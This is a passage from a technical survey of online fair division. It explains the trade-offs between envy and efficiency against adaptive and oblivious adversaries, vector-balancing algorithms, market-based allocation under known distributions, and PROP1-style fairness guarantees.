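Suppose an algorithm keeps envy below some limit $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. At any point, the adversary can make all the remaining items worthless to everyone, and envy then stays at its current level. So the limit has to hold after every item, not just the last one. Knowing $T$ in advance does not help, because the algorithm still does not know what the remaining items are worth.

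On the efficient path, agent 2 has nothing after 500 items and values agent 1's bundle at 50. If the other 500 items are worthless, agent 2's envy stays at 50. For general $T$ this envy is $\varepsilon T/2$, which is proportional to $T$, so an algorithm with vanishing envy cannot let that much envy build up in the hope of reducing it later.

The low value $\varepsilon$ has to be positive for this to work. If agent 2 did not want the first 500 items, agent 1 could take them all without causing envy. $\varepsilon$ must also stay fixed as $T$ grows, so that a lopsided split of a whole segment always creates envy proportional to $T$.

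### Small envy forces a nearly even split

Each agent's even share of a segment is $T/n^2$ items, or 250 in the example. Suppose some agent gets $y$ more than that from the first segment. Then another agent gets less than an even share, and because it values each item at $\varepsilon$ or more, it envies the agent with the extra items by at least $\varepsilon y$. So $y$ is at most $f(T)/\varepsilon$. The same reasoning limits how far an agent can fall below an even share.

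Later segments can be split less evenly, because an agent that got ahead earlier can fall behind without exceeding the envy limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in the example. If agent 1 gets 255 items in the first segment and agent 2 gets 245, agent 2's envy is exactly 1, and agent 1 values its own bundle at 10 more than agent 2's. In the second segment agent 1 values each item at only 0.1, so agent 2 can get up to 110 more items than agent 1, a split of 305 to 195, before agent 1's envy reaches 1.

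In general, if every earlier segment $j$ was within $x_j$ items of an even split, an agent can be ahead by at most $2\sum_j x_j$ when the next segment starts. Its margin plus the allowed envy, divided by $\varepsilon$, limits the next deviation. Solving this step by step gives

$$x_i = \frac{f(T)}{\varepsilon}\left(1+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^{i-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is $10f(T)$ for the first segment, $210f(T)$ for the second and $4{,}410f(T)$ for the third. These multiples do not depend on $T$, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so every deviation becomes negligible next to $T/n^2$ as $T$ grows.

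### What an even split costs

With 250 items from each half, each agent in the example gets $250 + 25 = 275$, where 500 was possible. The ratio is 0.55, and the theorem's threshold at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 0.6. For any number of agents, an even split reaches the fraction

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\varepsilon}{n} = \frac1n + \varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

of the best allocation, which is just below $1/n+\varepsilon$. The small gap of $\varepsilon/n$ leaves room for the deviations, provided that $T$ is large enough. With 10 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each agent gets 10.9% of what it could have had.

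A sequence of 1,000 items shows the arithmetic but is too short to force the conflict. Suppose the algorithm may let envy reach 10, which is 1% of $T$. It can split the first half 300 to 200 and give the whole second half to agent 2. The agents then end with 300 and 520 and no envy, and the result is well above the 0.6 threshold. Vanishing envy rules out a fixed 1% allowance, but the difference shows only in long sequences. If envy may grow to $\sqrt{T}$, the proof for an adaptive adversary requires about 85 million items for two agents and about 227 billion for three, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The proof uses loose estimates, and an exact calculation for the two-agent sequence lowers the first figure to about 4 million.

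The penalty rule from the previous section behaves as the proof predicts. On the same two-agent pattern with 10,000 items, using that section's setting of $s$ for two agents, agent 1 gets about 2,560 of the first 5,000 items, and agent 2 gets about 2,620 of the other 5,000. Their values are about 2,800 and 2,870. An even split would have given each agent 2,750, and the best allocation would have given each 5,000. The rule's gain over an even split grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so it tends to zero as a fraction of the total value.

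### Random choices and an adversary that cannot watch

An oblivious adversary cannot wait for envy to build up and then stop sending valuable items, which seems to give a randomised algorithm some room. The proof removes it with $n$ sequences. Sequence $I_i$ follows the original pattern for the first $i$ segments, and all its later items are worthless. For two agents:

| Sequence | Items 1–500 (agent 1, agent 2) | Items 501–1,000 (agent 1, agent 2) |
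|---|---|---|
| $I_1$ | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| $I_2$ | 1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1 |

The first 500 items have the same values in both cases, so the algorithm's random choices for them have the same distribution. The limit on envy in $I_1$ therefore also restricts what the algorithm can do in the first half of $I_2$.

Suppose an algorithm decides at random, before the first item arrives, how it will allocate the whole sequence. With probability 0.2 it gives every item to the agent who values it most, and otherwise it allocates at random. On $I_2$ each agent's expected value is $0.2 \times 500 + 0.8 \times 275 = 320$, which is 64% of the best allocation, and giving items to the agent who values them most leaves no envy at the end. But on $I_1$ that rule leaves agent 2 with nothing and envy of 50. This alone contributes 10 to the expected envy, or 1% of $T$, and the percentage is the same however long the sequence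 is, so the algorithm's envy does not vanish.

The same argument works for randomized algorithms if we use expected numbers of items. An agent's expected value on these sequences depends only on the expected number of items it gets from each segment. If agent 1 gets $y$ more items than agent 2 from the first segment in expectation, then the expected maximum envy on $I_1$ is at least $0.1y$. The expected numbers therefore satisfy the same inequalities as the actual numbers did for a deterministic algorithm, so each agent's expected value on $I_n$ is less than $1/n + \varepsilon$ of what was possible.

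Benadè and colleagues use a different argument, which also describes individual outcomes and not only the average. They choose a function $g(T)$ that grows without limit, but so slowly that $g(T)f(T)$ still grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, then $g(T) = T^{1/4}$ works. Suppose that, with probability at least $1/g(T)$, some agent's number of items in the first segment is at least $x$ away from an even share. Expected envy on $I_1$ is then at least $\varepsilon x/g(T)$, so $x$ is at most $g(T)f(T)/\varepsilon$. Repeating this for each segment shows that all the splits are nearly even with probability at least $1 - n/g(T)$. The rare exceptions add too little to the expected values to matter. Almost every outcome is therefore nearly as wasteful as an even split.

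### An earlier wording

Two of the five authors, Zeng and Psomas, had already published the theorem in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019). In that paper's abstract, they write instead that no algorithm whose envy grows more slowly than $T$ Pareto-dominates random allocation. Gkatzelis and colleagues describe the result in similar terms. Read literally, this would mean that no such algorithm makes some agents better off in expectation than random allocation does without ever making anyone worse off.

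The literal reading is false if some values can be zero. Under the Like rule, each agent who wants an item has at least a $1/n$ chance of getting it, and a higher chance if any agent doesn't want it. In the three-item example, the rule gives the agents expected values of 5 and 6, compared with 5 and 5 under random allocation. Cohen and colleagues note that it is also envy-free ex ante. On a fixed sequence, each item changes $f_{ij}$ by a bounded, independent amount with mean at most zero, so envy grows at most roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The Like rule therefore has vanishing envy and dominates random allocation.

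If all values are positive, the literal reading is true, but for a reason unrelated to envy. The first item may be the only one worth anything, so an algorithm that never does worse than random allocation must give each of the $n$ agents at least a $1/n$ chance of getting it. Because these chances sum to at most 1, each must be exactly $1/n$. The same applies to each later item, so even an algorithm that ignores fairness cannot dominate random allocation.

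Zeng and Psomas's bound is more informative than their summary because it rules out a guarantee of $1/n+\varepsilon$ even for algorithms that leave some agents worse off than random allocation would.

### Exact fairness in expectation

Aleksandrov and Walsh (2019), in *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities*, replaced vanishing envy with exact envy-freeness ex ante. They proved that no online rule is both envy-free ex ante and Pareto efficient ex ante. Two items are enough:

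| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 |

Item 1 may be the only item, so unless each agent has a 1/2 chance of getting it, one of them envies the other ex ante. With equal chances, each agent's expected value for its own bundle equals its expected value for the other's, so unequal chances for item 2 would also create envy. Each agent's expected total is therefore 1.5, although both could have had 2. Aleksandrov and Walsh extend this argument by induction to show that when all values are positive, a rule that is envy-free ex ante must give every agent an equal chance of every item.

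The loss here is a quarter, but other values can make it larger. If each agent values one item at 1 and the other at 0.1, and they prefer different items, each expects 0.55 when both could have received 1. Exact ex ante fairness can thus bring efficiency close to $1/n$ after only $n$ items. The theorem of Benadè and colleagues requires long sequences because it also covers algorithms that allow a little envy.

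When all the items are known in advance, the two properties are compatible. Aleksandrov and Walsh point to the probabilistic serial rule of Bogomolnaia and Moulin, under which agents "eat" their favourite remaining items at equal speed and the share an agent eats becomes their probability of getting the item. In the example, agent 1 eats item 2 while agent 2 eats item 1, so each gets a value of 2. The rule is efficient in a sense suited to rankings. For numerical values, a lottery can use as probabilities the fractions that would maximise Nash welfare if the items were divisible, because that division is both envy-free and Pareto efficient.

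Values of 0 and 1 are an exception even online. If every item that somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it, the sum of the agents' values equals the number of those items, which is the highest possible total. Every such allocation is therefore Pareto efficient, including those of the Like rule.

Aleksandrov and Walsh also show that efficiency depends on whether it is judged before or after a rule's random choices. Their Online Random Priority rule draws a random order of the agents once and gives each item to the first agent in that order who wants it. The rule is envy-free ex ante, and every allocation it produces is Pareto efficient. Any other rule that has both properties, and under which agents never gain by misreporting their values, produces the same distribution of allocations. But in the 1,000-item example, Online Random Priority gives everything to one agent, who values it at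 550, and the other agent's envy is also 550. Each agent's expected value is 275, the same as under random allocation, so the rule is no better than $1/n$ ex ante.

### How much depends on the measure

The scaling factor $\alpha$ is a lenient measure, because an allocation fails it only if everyone could gain by the same large factor at once. In the three-item example, suppose agent 1 gets items 1 and 3 and agent 2 gets item 2, for values of 5 and 4. Moving item 3 to agent 2 would raise agent 2's value by half without lowering agent 1's. But the allocation is still $\alpha$-Pareto efficient for every $\alpha$ below 1, because no allocation gives both agent 1 more than 5 and agent 2 more than 4. Zeng and Psomas define $\alpha$-Pareto efficiency slightly differently, requiring that no allocation makes every agent more than $1/\alpha$ times better off, so this allocation passes their definition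 even at $\alpha = 1$. If every agent's value is positive, the two definitions differ only at the exact threshold, which doesn't affect the theorem.

A Pareto efficient allocation can have low social welfare. If 1,000 items are each worth 0.01 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, giving them all to agent 1 is Pareto efficient but achieves 1% of the highest social welfare. However, an allocation that reaches a fraction $r$ of the highest social welfare is always $r$-Pareto efficient, because an allocation that improved on every $u_i/r$ would have social welfare above the maximum.

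This leniency strengthens the impossibility result, because an algorithm that cannot guarantee $1/n+\varepsilon$ on this scale cannot guarantee that fraction of the maximum social welfare either. On the theorem's sequence, the best allocation would make every agent almost $n$ times better off, and the algorithm's Nash welfare is below the maximum by nearly the same factor. The leniency weakens positive results, since an allocation that meets a $1/n$ guarantee can still be very wasteful.

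### Knowing the agents' total values

The possibility that later items are worthless constrains the algorithm only if it cannot rule that out. An algorithm that knows each agent's total value can distinguish $I_1$ from $I_2$ when the first item arrives, because the totals for agents 1 and 2 are 500 and 50 on $I_1$ but 550 each on $I_2$. As a share of these totals, the first item is worth 1/500 to each agent on $I_1$, while on $I_2$ it is worth ten times as much to agent 1 as to agent 2.

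Gkatzelis and colleagues study divisible items when each agent's total value is known. One of their rules splits each item in proportion to these normalised values. On $I_1$ it divides every item evenly. On $I_2$ it gives 10/11 of each item to the agent who prefers it, so both agents end with about 459. They prove that with two agents, the rule always gives each agent at least half of its total value and reaches at least 82.8% of the highest social welfare, measured in normalised values.

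For indivisible items, the same fractions can serve as lottery probabilities. The expected values do not change, and with separate draws for each item, envy on a fixed sequence grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. By the link between welfare and $\alpha$, this lottery is 0.828-Pareto efficient ex ante, well above the limit of one half that applies when totals are unknown. So the theorem fails for two agents once their totals are known. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) shows that known totals are enough to guarantee PROP1 but not any fixed fraction of EFX, a stricter version of EF1 in which removing any single item from the envied bundle, even the least valuable, must end the envy.

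### Worst-case and ordinary sequences

The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee on every sequence. Its hard sequence has a special order, in which all the items that agent 1 wants come first and the algorithm has no information about whether any items that agent 2 wants will follow. Benadè and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between fairness and efficiency if they don't know how agents' values are distributed or if they need worst-case guarantees.

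Shuffling the same 1,000 items removes most of the difficulty. Suppose each item goes to the agent who values it at 1. Agent 2 envies agent 1 only while agent 1 has more than ten times as many items, which is likely only near the start. The chance that the first five items all go to the same agent is about one in sixteen, and even then the other agent's envy is 0.5. By the end, each agent has all 500 items it values at 1, and neither envies the other.

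## Values fixed in advance or drawn at random

Envy must grow roughly as the square root of $T$ when an adversary can react to every allocation. If the values are fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices, envy can be far smaller, but the worst-case limit on efficiency does not change. That limit disappears when items are drawn at random from a distribution the algorithm knows.

### Envy as a balancing problem

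The algorithms for an oblivious adversary come from online vector balancing, where each arriving vector is added to a running total or subtracted from it. The vectors have length at most 1, and the aim is to keep every coordinate of the total close to zero at all times.

With two agents, an item's two values form a vector. Giving the item to agent 1 adds this vector to a running total, and giving it to agent 2 subtracts it. For example, if items worth (1, 0.5), (0.2, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) arrive and agent 1 gets the first and third, the total is (1.4, 0.1). Agent 1 values its own bundle at 1.4 more than agent 2's, and agent 2 envies agent 1 by 0.1. If the absolute value of each coordinate always stays within some limit, so does envy. Since both values can be 1, an item's vector can be as long as $\sqrt 2$, so envy bounds are larger by that factor than balancing bounds for vectors of length at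 most 1.

In the many-colour version for more agents, the algorithm gives each vector one of $n$ colours and tries to keep the sums of any two colours close in every coordinate. Each colour stands for a recipient, and each coordinate for one agent's values. This requires more than low envy. Halpern and colleagues point out that a balancing algorithm must also handle negative entries and must prevent any agent from strongly preferring its own bundle, even though such a preference causes no problem for fairness.

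### From log T to its square root

An oblivious adversary cannot keep presenting vectors at right angles to the total if the algorithm's random choices hide that total. These choices must also push the total back toward zero, because simple coin flips let it drift about $\sqrt T$ away even when every item is worth 1 to both agents.

Ryan Alweiss, Yang Liu and Mehtaab Sawhney published such a method in 2021. It flips a coin for each vector, biased against the current total, which keeps the total within order $\log T$ with high probability. The method also handles many colours.

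*Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization* (Kulkarni, Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) lowered the bound to order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Its method keeps the total's spread in every direction below a constant, with Gaussian-like tails, so the chance that the total exceeds $\lambda$ in a given direction is at most $2e^{-\lambda^2/100}$. A $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ is enough to make this chance small over all $T$ steps together. In the earlier method the spread could grow as $\sqrt{\log T}$, which added a second factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ to the bound.

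The proof rounds the vectors to a fine grid and arranges every sequence the adversary could choose in a very large tree. Each branch leaving a node is one choice of the next vector, and each path from the root to a leaf is a full sequence. An oblivious adversary commits to a path in advance, so the algorithm can draw a sign for every branch at the start and use the signs along the path as the vectors arrive. The proof then only needs a distribution over signs for which the signed sum of the vectors along each path has Gaussian-like tails. An adaptive adversary could defeat this method by choosing vectors that lead to a path with a large sum.

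The signs come from a theorem of Wojciech Banaszczyk about a single sequence that is known in advance. If a convex region contains a standard Gaussian vector with probability at least $1-1/(2T)$, then some choice of signs keeps every partial sum inside a copy of the region scaled up by a factor of five. Kulkarni and colleagues extend this from a path to a tree, with the number of branches in place of $T$. But the tree is so large that the region would have to be huge, and the adversary could plan against the theorem's single fixed set of signs.

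Replacing each branch with $N$ copies that point in mutually perpendicular directions solves both problems. The proof applies the theorem once to this larger tree, and choosing one of the $N$ copies at random then gives random signs for the original tree. The region used in the proof contains exactly the outcomes for which this random choice has Gaussian-like tails. Copying makes the tree $N$ times larger, but as $N$ grows, the chance that a Gaussian vector falls outside the region shrinks fast enough to offset this increase.

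The resulting algorithm takes time exponential in both the number of vectors and the number of coordinates. *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization in Linear Time* (Aden-Ali, 2026) gives a linear-time algorithm with a bound of the same order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro discovered the algorithm and the main proof, which Aden-Ali then checked and rewrote.

The method runs three random walks, each starting from a standard Gaussian position. When a vector $v$ arrives, each walk moves by $+v$, moves by $-v$ or stays put, with probabilities that keep its position exactly Gaussian. A single walk would not be enough, because nobody would get the item when it stayed put. But each walk moves in each direction with probability at most 1/3, and moves with total probability at least 1/3. These limits allow the three walks to be linked so that their moves always add up to $+v$ or $-v$, and that sum decides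 who gets the item. Since the starting positions sum to zero, the running total of the moves is always the sum of three standard Gaussian vectors, though they are not independent.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no coordinate of the total ever exceeds $\sqrt{18\ln(2T^2/\delta)}$. For two agents and $\delta = 0.01$, this limits envy to about 29 when $T$ is 10,000 items and about 39 when $T$ is 100 million, while $\sqrt T$ rises from 100 to 10,000.

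### More than two agents

Halpern and colleagues proved the $\sqrt{\log T}$ bound for any fixed number of agents. They place the agents at the leaves of a binary tree, and each item moves down from the root. At each fork, a balancing algorithm sends the item left or right to keep the value on each side in proportion to the number of agents there. With three agents, two thirds of the value goes left, where another fork splits it in half, and one third goes right.

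If each fork is accurate to within some error $B$, a child's error is at most two thirds of its parent's error plus $B$, so the error never exceeds $3B$, however deep the tree is. By every agent's valuation, each bundle is therefore within $3B$ of an even share, and any two bundles are within $6B$ of each other.

An uneven fork needs a weighted form of balancing. For a two-to-one split, the algorithm adds either $v/3$ or $-2v/3$ to the total. Halpern and colleagues start from a fractional choice that balances exactly, then round the fractions one binary digit at a time. In each round, they use the tree theorem of Kulkarni and colleagues to decide which fractions to round up and which to round down. The error from rounding each digit is half the error from the digit to its left, so the errors add up to a constant multiple of the largest. If the number of agents is a power of two, every fork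 is an even split, and Aden-Ali's faster method applies.

### A lower bound with a small probability

For vector balancing, Kulkarni and colleagues show that an oblivious adversary can force a discrepancy of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ almost every time. The corresponding result for envy is weaker. Halpern and colleagues reuse the chain of states from the adaptive lower bound, but on only $\log_2 T$ items. When $T$ is 10,000, that is about 13 items, and 13 two-way decisions produce at most 8,192 sequences. The adversary picks one of these sequences at random and makes all later items worthless. Whatever the algorithm does, at least one sequence is bad for it, so the adversary picks a bad one with probability at least $1/T$.

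The envy on the bad sequence is of order $(\log T)^{r/2}$ for any $r < 1$, so no algorithm can keep envy well below $\sqrt{\log T}$ with probability greater than $1-1/T$. But an event this rare adds almost nothing to expected envy, so the theorem does not show that expected envy must grow with $T$.

### Why efficiency does not improve

Lower envy does not bring better efficiency, because the impossibility theorem of the previous section already holds against an oblivious adversary. The balancing algorithms make every agent value every bundle, including the agent's own, at nearly $1/n$ of the agent's total value for all items. The result is therefore no more efficient than random allocation, even when the agents want completely different items.

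A tighter limit on envy makes the conflict appear with fewer items, because it forces a more even split of each segment. For two agents and a low value of 0.1, the theorem's calculation requires about 30,000 items if envy may grow as $\sqrt{\ln T}$, compared with 85 million if it may grow as $\sqrt T$.

### Items drawn from a fixed distribution

Benadè and colleagues avoid the conflict between fairness and efficiency in their two random models. Items come in finitely many types, and the algorithm knows how likely each type is and how much each agent values it.

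In the easier model, where all values are independent draws from one distribution, it is enough to give each item to the agent who values it most and break ties at random. If all values are always equal, the agents take turns instead. Each agent gets about $1/n$ of the items and values them more, on average, than the items the others got. John Dickerson and colleagues made essentially this argument in 2014 for items that are all available at once.

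The rule fails in the harder model, where one agent may value everything more highly. Giving each item to the agent for whom it falls at the highest percentile of that agent's own values would be fairer, but it wastes value. Suppose agent 1's values range from 0 to 1 and agent 2's from 0.49 to 0.51. An item worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.51 to agent 2 goes to agent 2, while two items each worth 0.1 to agent 1 and 0.49 to agent 2 go to agent 1. Swapping them would raise agent 1's total from 0.2 to 0.9 and agent 2's from 0.51 to 0.98.

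Benadè and colleagues instead solve a divisible problem before any item arrives. They treat each type as one divisible item, whose value to an agent is the value of the type multiplied by its probability. Here is an example with two types:

| | Type a | Type b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1's value | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2's value | 0.5 | 1 |

The divisible values are therefore 0.5 and 0.5 for agent 1, and 0.25 and 0.5 for agent 2. The next step is to solve the Eisenberg–Gale program, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959. It chooses fractions $x_{ij}$ of each type $j$ to maximise

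$$\sum_i e_i \log \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ is a budget of artificial money for agent $i$. The solution comes with a price for each type. At those prices everything sells, and each agent spends its whole budget on the types that give it the most value per unit of price. If the budgets are equal, the solution has the highest Nash welfare. It is also envy-free, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle.

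In the example, agent 1 buys all of type a and agent 2 buys all of type b, each at a price of 1. When an item arrives, each agent receives it with probability equal to the fraction of that type the agent bought.

### Why every outcome is efficient

The online allocation is Pareto efficient whatever the draws are. If we divide each agent's values by the best value per unit of price it can get, no agent values a type at more than its price, and anyone who buys a type values it at exactly its price. An allocation that gives each item only to agents who bought some of its type therefore maximizes the sum of these rescaled values. Any change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would raise this sum, so no such change exists. The argument does not depend on how many items of each type arrive.

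Fairness does depend on the draws. In the example, agent 1 values both bundles equally in expectation, so the difference between its values for them is a random walk. After 10,000 items, this difference has a standard deviation of 100, and agent 1 envies agent 2 about half the time. For any distribution, this first version of the algorithm has expected envy of at most order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### Adjusting the budgets

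The remedy is to turn ties into strict preferences. Agent 2 values its own bundle at twice agent 1's, so it can spare something. Move a tenth of type b to agent 1, leave the prices alone, and change the budgets to 1.1 and 0.9. The fractions still solve the Eisenberg–Gale program with these new budgets, so the online allocation remains Pareto efficient. The expected values per arriving item are now:

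| | Own bundle | Other's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Agent 1's lead now grows by 0.1 per item on average, while its random fluctuations grow only as $\sqrt T$. The chance that agent 1 is envious is about 13% after 100 items and below 0.1% after 1,000.

With more agents, adjustments can interfere with each other. Zeng and Psomas give the full procedure, which tracks a graph with an arrow from agent $i$ to agent $j$ whenever $i$ values $j$'s bundle as much as its own. When budgets are equal, an arrow means that everything $j$ bought is also a best buy for $i$. Agent $i$ can therefore take items from $j$ at the current prices, and the result is still a solution as long as the budgets change to match.

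The procedure first deals with circles of arrows, in which each agent is indifferent to the next. If some agent in a circle is not indifferent to the agent two places ahead, each agent takes items of equal total price from the next one, chosen so that at least one arrow disappears. This leaves all budgets unchanged. If every agent in a group is indifferent to every other, the group pools its items and shares them equally.

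The remaining arrows run between groups and form no circles. The procedure passes small amounts of items backward along them, so a group at the start of a chain gains and the groups at the end lose, as agent 1 gained from agent 2 in the example. The amounts are small enough to create no new envy or indifference. Each round removes at least one arrow, and there are at most $n^2-n$ arrows, so the process ends.

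Only groups of agents with identical bundles are left. Agents in the same group have the same values, up to a constant factor, for the types they receive, so no adjustment could separate them. As each item arrives, the algorithm therefore draws a group and gives the item to the member who, as all members agree, has received the least value so far.

Benadè and colleagues thus guarantee that envy between two agents in the same group never exceeds the value of one item, and that the probability of any envy between two agents in different groups tends to zero as $T$ grows. Even an algorithm that ignores efficiency cannot extend either guarantee to every pair. Two agents who value every item at 1 cannot both be free of envy after an odd number of items, and no online algorithm can guarantee EF1 in every outcome.

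The algorithm relies on knowing the distribution. PACE, a market rule described in the section on Nash welfare, instead adjusts prices as items arrive.

### What the fixed distribution hides

The guarantee holds once $T$ is large enough, and how large depends on the distribution. If agent 2's value for type a is 0.98 instead of 0.5, agent 2 can give up very little of type b without envying agent 1. The best adjustment then moves only 0.5% of type b and gives each agent an average lead of 0.005 per item. With that lead, reducing the chance of envy below 0.1% takes roughly 400,000 items instead of 1,000.

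If the distribution may change with $T$, the probability of envy need not approach zero as the sequence gets longer. For example, the gap between the agents could shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, so that the lead never outgrows the random fluctuations. Alternatively, each item could have probability $1/T$ of being a type worth more than all the other items together. Exactly one such item then arrives with probability about 37%, and everyone who doesn't get it envies the agent who does.

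Giving each item to the agent who values it most can also make envy grow as $\sqrt T$. If all values lie between $1-1/T$ and 1, the agent with the highest value is effectively random and every item is worth about 1 to everyone, so envy grows as it does under a lottery.

Halpern and colleagues found an algorithm that needs no such assumption when the agents are identical, meaning that every value is drawn independently from the same distribution. The algorithm does not need to know this distribution. For any whole number $c$, the final envy is at most $c+1$ with probability $1-O(T^{-c/2})$. For example, the probability that envy exceeds 3 is $O(1/T)$. The hidden constant depends on the number of agents but not on the distribution.

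The algorithm gives most items to the agent who values them most and uses the last $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sqrt T\log T$ items to repair the envy this causes. In the repair phase, it sets aside any agents who have pulled ahead of the rest by at least $\sqrt T\log T$ items since the phase began, and gives each item to whichever of the remaining agents is envied least. With high probability, an agent who is that many repair items ahead of another envies it by at most $c$. Also with high probability, there is never a circle of agents who each envy the next by more than $c$, so the algorithm can always find a recipient whom nobody envies by more than $c$. The new item then raises any agent's envy of the recipient by at most 1.

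With two agents and a million items, the repair phase takes up about 1.4% of the sequence. With ten agents it takes up 62%, and because this phase ignores the values of the arriving items, the method loses Pareto efficiency. With ten agents and 10,000 items, the repair phase would be longer than the whole sequence.

Avoiding envy and balancing vectors are equally hard against an oblivious adversary, but not when values are drawn at random. Envy can then be kept constant, whereas Halpern and colleagues show that vector balancing has a total of order at least $\sqrt{\log T/\log\log T}$ with high probability, even when every coordinate is an independent uniform draw between −1 and 1. The problems differ because a balancing algorithm has to correct every surplus, while a large surplus in an agent's own favour causes that agent no envy.

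### Fair shares in expectation only

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, require a much weaker fairness guarantee and use much less information. They consider a single random item, which the agents can divide or allocate by lottery. Each agent must expect at least $1/n$ of its expected value for the whole item, with no condition on individual outcomes. The rule uses the agents' values for the item and each agent's average value, but no other information about the distribution.

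If the agents' average values are unknown, only an equal split is fair, because a value of 5 could be far below or far above an agent's average. If they are known, the rule can divide each value by the agent's average. For two agents, call the results $x$ and $y$, with $x \le y$. The *Top-Heavy* rule gives the whole item to the agent with $y$ if $y \ge 2x$. Otherwise it gives the agent with $x$ a share of $1-y/(2x)$ and the rest to the agent with $y$.

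An agent's value from the item is then always at least its own normalised value minus half of the other's. Since both normalised values average 1, the agent's expected value is at least 1/2. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no other fair rule that uses the same information and treats the agents equally achieves higher social welfare, measured in normalised values, for any item.

In the example with types a and b, agent 1's normalised values are 1 and 1, and agent 2's are 0.67 and 1.33. Top-Heavy gives agent 1 three quarters of type a and a third of type b. The agents' expected values are 0.542 and 0.528, for a total of 1.069, which is 91.7% of the maximum of 1.167. The worst case for two agents is 91.4%. A rule that used the probabilities of the types could keep agent 1 at 0.542 and raise agent 2 to 0.611, so the lack of this information reduces efficiency.

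With many agents, the worst-case loss is a factor of about $\sqrt n/2$. Most of this loss comes from requiring fairness, since even the best fair rule with full knowledge of the distribution loses nearly as much. The loss is much smaller in typical cases. For example, if values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best possible social welfare is only about 1.32 times Top-Heavy's, however many agents there are. Requiring no envy in expectation, instead of only a fair share, raises the worst-case factor from order $\sqrt n$ to order $n$.

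## Guarantees that allow for one missing item

A lottery can give an agent its fair share in expectation but still leave it with nothing. Bounds on envy apply to the final allocation, but they can be too loose to prevent this. A third fairness test, PROP1, counts one missed item towards each agent's proportional share. Several 2026 papers study what fraction of PROP1 an online algorithm can guarantee, which depends mainly on the adversary.

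### The definitions and how they relate

Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s value for its own bundle, $V_i$ its value for all the items, and $b_i$ its value for the best item it missed. An allocation is PROP1 if $u_i + b_i \ge V_i/n$ for every agent, and it reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of PROP1 if $u_i + b_i \ge \alpha V_i/n$ for every agent. PROP$k$ lets each agent count its $k$ best missed items.

EF$k$ allows removals instead of additions. Any envy must disappear once the envious agent removes the $k$ items it values most from the other agent's bundle. For EFX, removing any single item from that bundle must be enough. An agent's *maximin share* is the most it could guarantee itself by dividing all the items into $n$ bundles and receiving the worst one, so it never exceeds the proportional share.

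Suppose two agents both value three items at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 gets the 10 and a 1, and agent 2 gets the other 1. This allocation is EF1 because removing the 10 from agent 1's bundle ends agent 2's envy. It isn't EFX, because removing the 1 instead leaves agent 1 with 10 and agent 2 with 1. Agent 2's maximin share is 2, because it could split the items into one bundle with the 10 and another with both 1s, but it gets only 1.

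EF1 implies PROP1. Under EF1, agent $i$ values every bundle at no more than $u_i + b_i$, so summing over the $n$ bundles gives $V_i \le n(u_i+b_i)$. The same argument shows that EF$k$ implies PROP$k$.

Giving every agent its maximin share also implies PROP1. Suppose agent $i$ does not get PROP1, so $V_i > n(u_i+b_i)$. Adding one missed item that the agent values to its bundle makes that bundle worth more than $u_i$. The other missed items can then go into $n-1$ new bundles, starting a new bundle whenever the current one is worth more than $u_i$. Each new bundle takes at most $u_i+b_i$, so there is enough value to fill them all. Agent $i$ could therefore split the items into $n$ bundles that are each worth more than $u_i$, so its maximin share is more than $u_i$.

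PROP1 does not imply EF1 or guarantee an agent its maximin share. In the three-item example from the first section, agent 2 values all the items at 10 in total and can receive only the item it values at 2. Adding a missed item worth 4 brings it to 6, above its proportional share of 5, so the allocation is PROP1. It is not EF1, because the other agent's items are still worth 4 to agent 2 after one is removed. Agent 2 also gets less than its maximin share, which is 4.

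### Why vanishing envy is not enough

The penalty rule from the second section limits envy to order $\sqrt T$ when no item can be worth more than 1. How strong this guarantee is depends on the values of the items that arrive. Suppose 10,000 items arrive, each worth 0.01 to both of two agents, and agent 1 gets them all. Agent 2's envy is 100, which is $\sqrt T$, or 0.01 per item. More generally, if each of $T$ items is worth $1/\sqrt T$ and agent 1 gets them all, agent 2's envy is exactly $\sqrt T$, so its envy per item tends to 0 as $T$ grows, even though it gets nothing. In the example, agent 2's proportional share is 50 and its best missed item is worth 0.01, so it reaches 0.02% of what PROP1 requires. This fraction is $2/T$, so it also tends to 0 as $T$ grows.

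A bound on envy uses the largest value an item could have had, while PROP1 uses the best item that did arrive. The deficit rule of Kahana and colleagues avoids this mismatch because it guarantees $u_i \ge V_i/n - c_t b_i$. Since $b_i \le u_i+b_i$, $u_i+b_i$ is at least $1/c_t$ of the proportional share. This fraction is 1/237 for 10 agents and 10,000 items, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$.

### No fixed fraction against an adaptive adversary

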